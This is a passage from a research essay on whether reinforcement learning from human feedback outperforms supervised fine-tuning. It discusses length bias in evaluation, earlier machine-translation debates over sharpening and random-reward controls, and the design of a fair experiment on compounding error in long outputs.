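Length bias makes the first prediction particularly hard to test. If researchers sort existing responses by length, RLHF may seem to gain more on long outputs only because the judge gives longer outputs higher scores. They need to set the length in the task, for example by asking both models for a summary of a given size. Chu and colleagues and Hou and colleagues avoid this bias by checking for correct answers, though their scores can still depend on whether a model uses the expected format.

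### The dispute in machine translation

Machine translation researchers argued over the same question before RLHF became common. They used reinforcement learning to raise BLEU directly, partly to remove exposure bias, as Ranzato and colleagues had proposed. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) obtained competitive results on three large translation tasks and set a new record on Chinese to English, but described the training as unstable.

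The gains were hard to reproduce against strong baselines. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning rarely improved on newer architectures combined with back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by machine-translating ordinary text. It also cites a 2016 system whose BLEU scores rose after reinforcement learning, though human judges did not rate its translations any better.

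Choshen and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, traced gains to effects other than learning from the reward. One such effect could be sharpening, in which training makes already likely words more likely. Suppose sharpening raises the probability a model gives the best next word from 60 to 90 percent. Sampled translations will improve, even if the reward contained no information about which words were right. This improvement would not come from recovering from mistakes, and a developer could get much of it by lowering the sampling temperature. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed these criticisms.

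A researcher can separate the two explanations by training with a reward that carries no information. The algebra behind the SPIN result shows that a constant reward leaves the model unchanged on average. But a single run still reinforces whatever the model happens to write, so chance can push it toward fewer, more likely words. Hou and colleagues cite studies of current reasoning models in which performance improved under suitable conditions with random rewards, or with training that only made the model's predictions more certain. Without such a control, a researcher making a comparison with SFT may credit the reward, or practice, with a gain that comes from sharpening.

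### A fair comparison

A comparison that isolated the effect of practice would give both methods the same starting model, prompts, human judgments, number of distinct responses and computing time. It would tune both equally carefully, repeat each run with several random seeds and score the results in a way that doesn't reward length or format. It would also include a model trained by SFT on the final outputs of the reinforcement learning run. If that model does as well as the one that practiced, a model can get the benefit from the text alone, without practicing.

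Of the recent comparisons above, the experiment by Hou and colleagues comes closest to this design. It matched the starting model, the problems, the number of answers and, roughly, the amount of gradient computation, and it included SFT on outputs of the RL-trained model. Its reward was a check for correct answers, so it doesn't test human feedback. It allowed answers as long as 8,192 tokens during reinforcement learning, but Hou and colleagues reported no results by length.

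Testing the effect of length with such a design requires tasks whose later steps are no harder than the early ones, such as the running totals that Sinha and colleagues used. Researchers could set the task at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and measure each model's error rate per step, both when it continues from its own earlier text and when it continues from an error-free version. The theory of compounding error predicts that the SFT model's error rate will rise with length on its own text but stay flat on the error-free version, and that the RLHF model's error rate on its own text will rise less or not at all. If the SFT model's error rate rises equally on both versions, the cause is the length of the context rather than the model's own mistakes.
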